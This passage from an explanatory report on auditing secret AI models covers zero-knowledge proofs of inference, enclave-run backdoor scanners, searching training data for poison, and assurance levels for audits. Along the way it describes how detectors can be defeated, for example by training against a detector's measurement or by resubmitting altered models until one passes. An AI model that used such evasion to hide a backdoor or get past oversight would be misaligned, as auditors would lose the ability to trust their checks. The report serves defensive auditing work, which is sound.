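without revealing w or r. M is the procedure for running the model. The developer's software expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials, commits to them, and then has to give their values at a random point it couldn't predict. If an equation is false, its two sides are different polynomials, and different polynomials of degree D agree at no more than D points. With a degree of one million and 2^61 possible points, a false equation passes with a probability of at most about 4 × 10^−13. Random masking prevents the revealed values from giving away the weights.

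These proofs are still slow. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes and produced a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If proving time grows in proportion to model size, one pass through a model with a trillion parameters would take about 19 hours. In *zkPyTorch* (2025), Tiancheng Xie and colleagues reported a proving time of about 150 seconds per token for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, proving an answer of 500 tokens takes about 21 hours.

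An auditor can save time by asking for proofs of only some answers. Suppose the developer commits to 10,000 answers, and the auditor then picks 100 at random. If the developer faked 5% of the 10,000, the chance that all 100 are genuine is about 0.95^100, or 0.6%. This works only if the developer can't change the answers after learning which ones the auditor picked.

The usual methods also reveal the architecture, because the person checking the proof has to know which calculation it covers. An enclave is currently more practical for a developer that keeps its architecture secret.

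### A secret scanner for a secret model

Suppose an auditor wants to check a secret model for backdoors without showing the developer how the scanner works. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties can run hidden code on hidden data. With published hashes added, the check could go as follows:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, and the auditor publishes a hash of the scanner. Neither can now secretly swap its material.
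2. They agree on the software for the enclave and on what it may release, such as "alarm" or "no alarm".
3. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but can't see inside.
4. Each side checks the attestation report and uploads its material in encrypted form. The enclave compares the weights and the scanner with the published hashes.
5. Each side reads the other's code with the secret parts blacked out. The software confirms that those parts use only approved operations, such as adding two matrices, which can't send data anywhere.
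6. Both sides give their approval. The enclave runs the scanner, signs the result together with the two hashes, and shuts down.

The signed result supports some conclusions much better than others.

| Conclusion | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| This scanner gave this result on these weights | The chips, their signing keys and the agreed software |
| Neither side obtained the other's material | The same, plus the approved list and the limit on output |
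| Customers are using these weights | A separate check of the servers that customers use |
| The model has no backdoor | How well the scanner finds backdoors of this kind |

Enclaves could also help check customers' servers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* examines how to use enclaves for ordinary requests, with attestation of the running software.

A signed scan result is only as reliable as the scanner. Suppose 1% of models like this one have a backdoor, and the scanner performs as Microsoft's did in its own tests, finding 41 of 47 backdoors with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.13%. If the trigger is a topic that the scanner can't detect, the probability stays at 1%, even though the signature is still valid.

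Keeping the scanner secret prevents a developer from training a model directly against its measurement. Khilar defeated a detector that way, by adding the detector's measurement to the training loss. But a dishonest developer could still submit altered versions of the model until one passed, so the auditor should limit the number of runs.

The developer has to worry about leaks as well. If the scanner reports ten possible triggers of ten tokens each, from a vocabulary of 128,000, its output can carry about 1,700 bits. A scanner designed to leak information could encode details of the architecture in those bits. The enclave can prevent this by sending the suspected triggers only to the developer and sending the auditor only the alarm.

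### Searching the training data

An auditor can also search the training data for poison without copying the data. AL3 includes controlled querying of datasets, in which the developer keeps the data and the auditor receives only the answers to its queries.

The developer first has to commit to the dataset's contents. It can hash every document, hash the results together in pairs, and repeat until only one hash remains, which it publishes. When the auditor picks a document at random, the developer shows the document and the hashes that link it to the published hash. For a dataset of a billion documents, each check needs only about 30 of these linking hashes.

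Random sampling is a poor way to find a small amount of poison. A sample of 0.1% of the documents would miss all 250 poisoned ones about 78% of the time. A 1% sample would miss them all only 8% of the time, but if the dataset had 11 trillion tokens, the sample would contain 110 billion. The auditor would still have to recognise the poison.

Searching for particular strings works better if the auditor knows what to look for. Good candidates include the suspected triggers that the scanner found and the names of important customers. The system could report how many documents contain a string, where they came from and when the crawler collected them. If 250 documents contain the same odd phrase and all appeared in one week, someone should read them.

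The developer may fear that such searches will also reveal which copyrighted books it used. Differential privacy can help by adding random noise to each count. If the noise has a standard deviation of 14, a count of one looks much like a count of zero, but a count of 250 still stands out. However, if the auditor can repeat a search 100 times with fresh noise and average the results, the standard deviation falls to 1.4. The system therefore has to limit the total number of searches or give the same noisy answer whenever a search is repeated.

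The published hash shows that the dataset hasn't changed since the developer committed to it, but not that the model was trained on it. Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues addressed this in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) with zero-knowledge proofs that cover the training itself. They demonstrated the method on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are tiny compared with a frontier language model. For larger models, auditors have to compare training logs with records of how much computing the developer used.

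### How much assurance an audit gives

An accurate test of one model can still mislead people about the company, which may be running a more dangerous version internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What may still escape them | Estimated cost |
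|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, logits, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, staff interviews, parts of the training data | Hidden training runs, problems in systems they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access, all training data, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
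| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. METR's study of Anthropic matched an AAL-2 audit in length and use of interviews, but its scope was much narrower. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing that is possible and what companies have put in place.

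Short testing periods make that gap harder to close. Legal agreements and code review for an enclave could easily take longer than the few days some testers get before a release. The two sides would have to settle the contract, inspect the software and practise with a stand-in model while the real model was still in training, then load the real weights when training was done.
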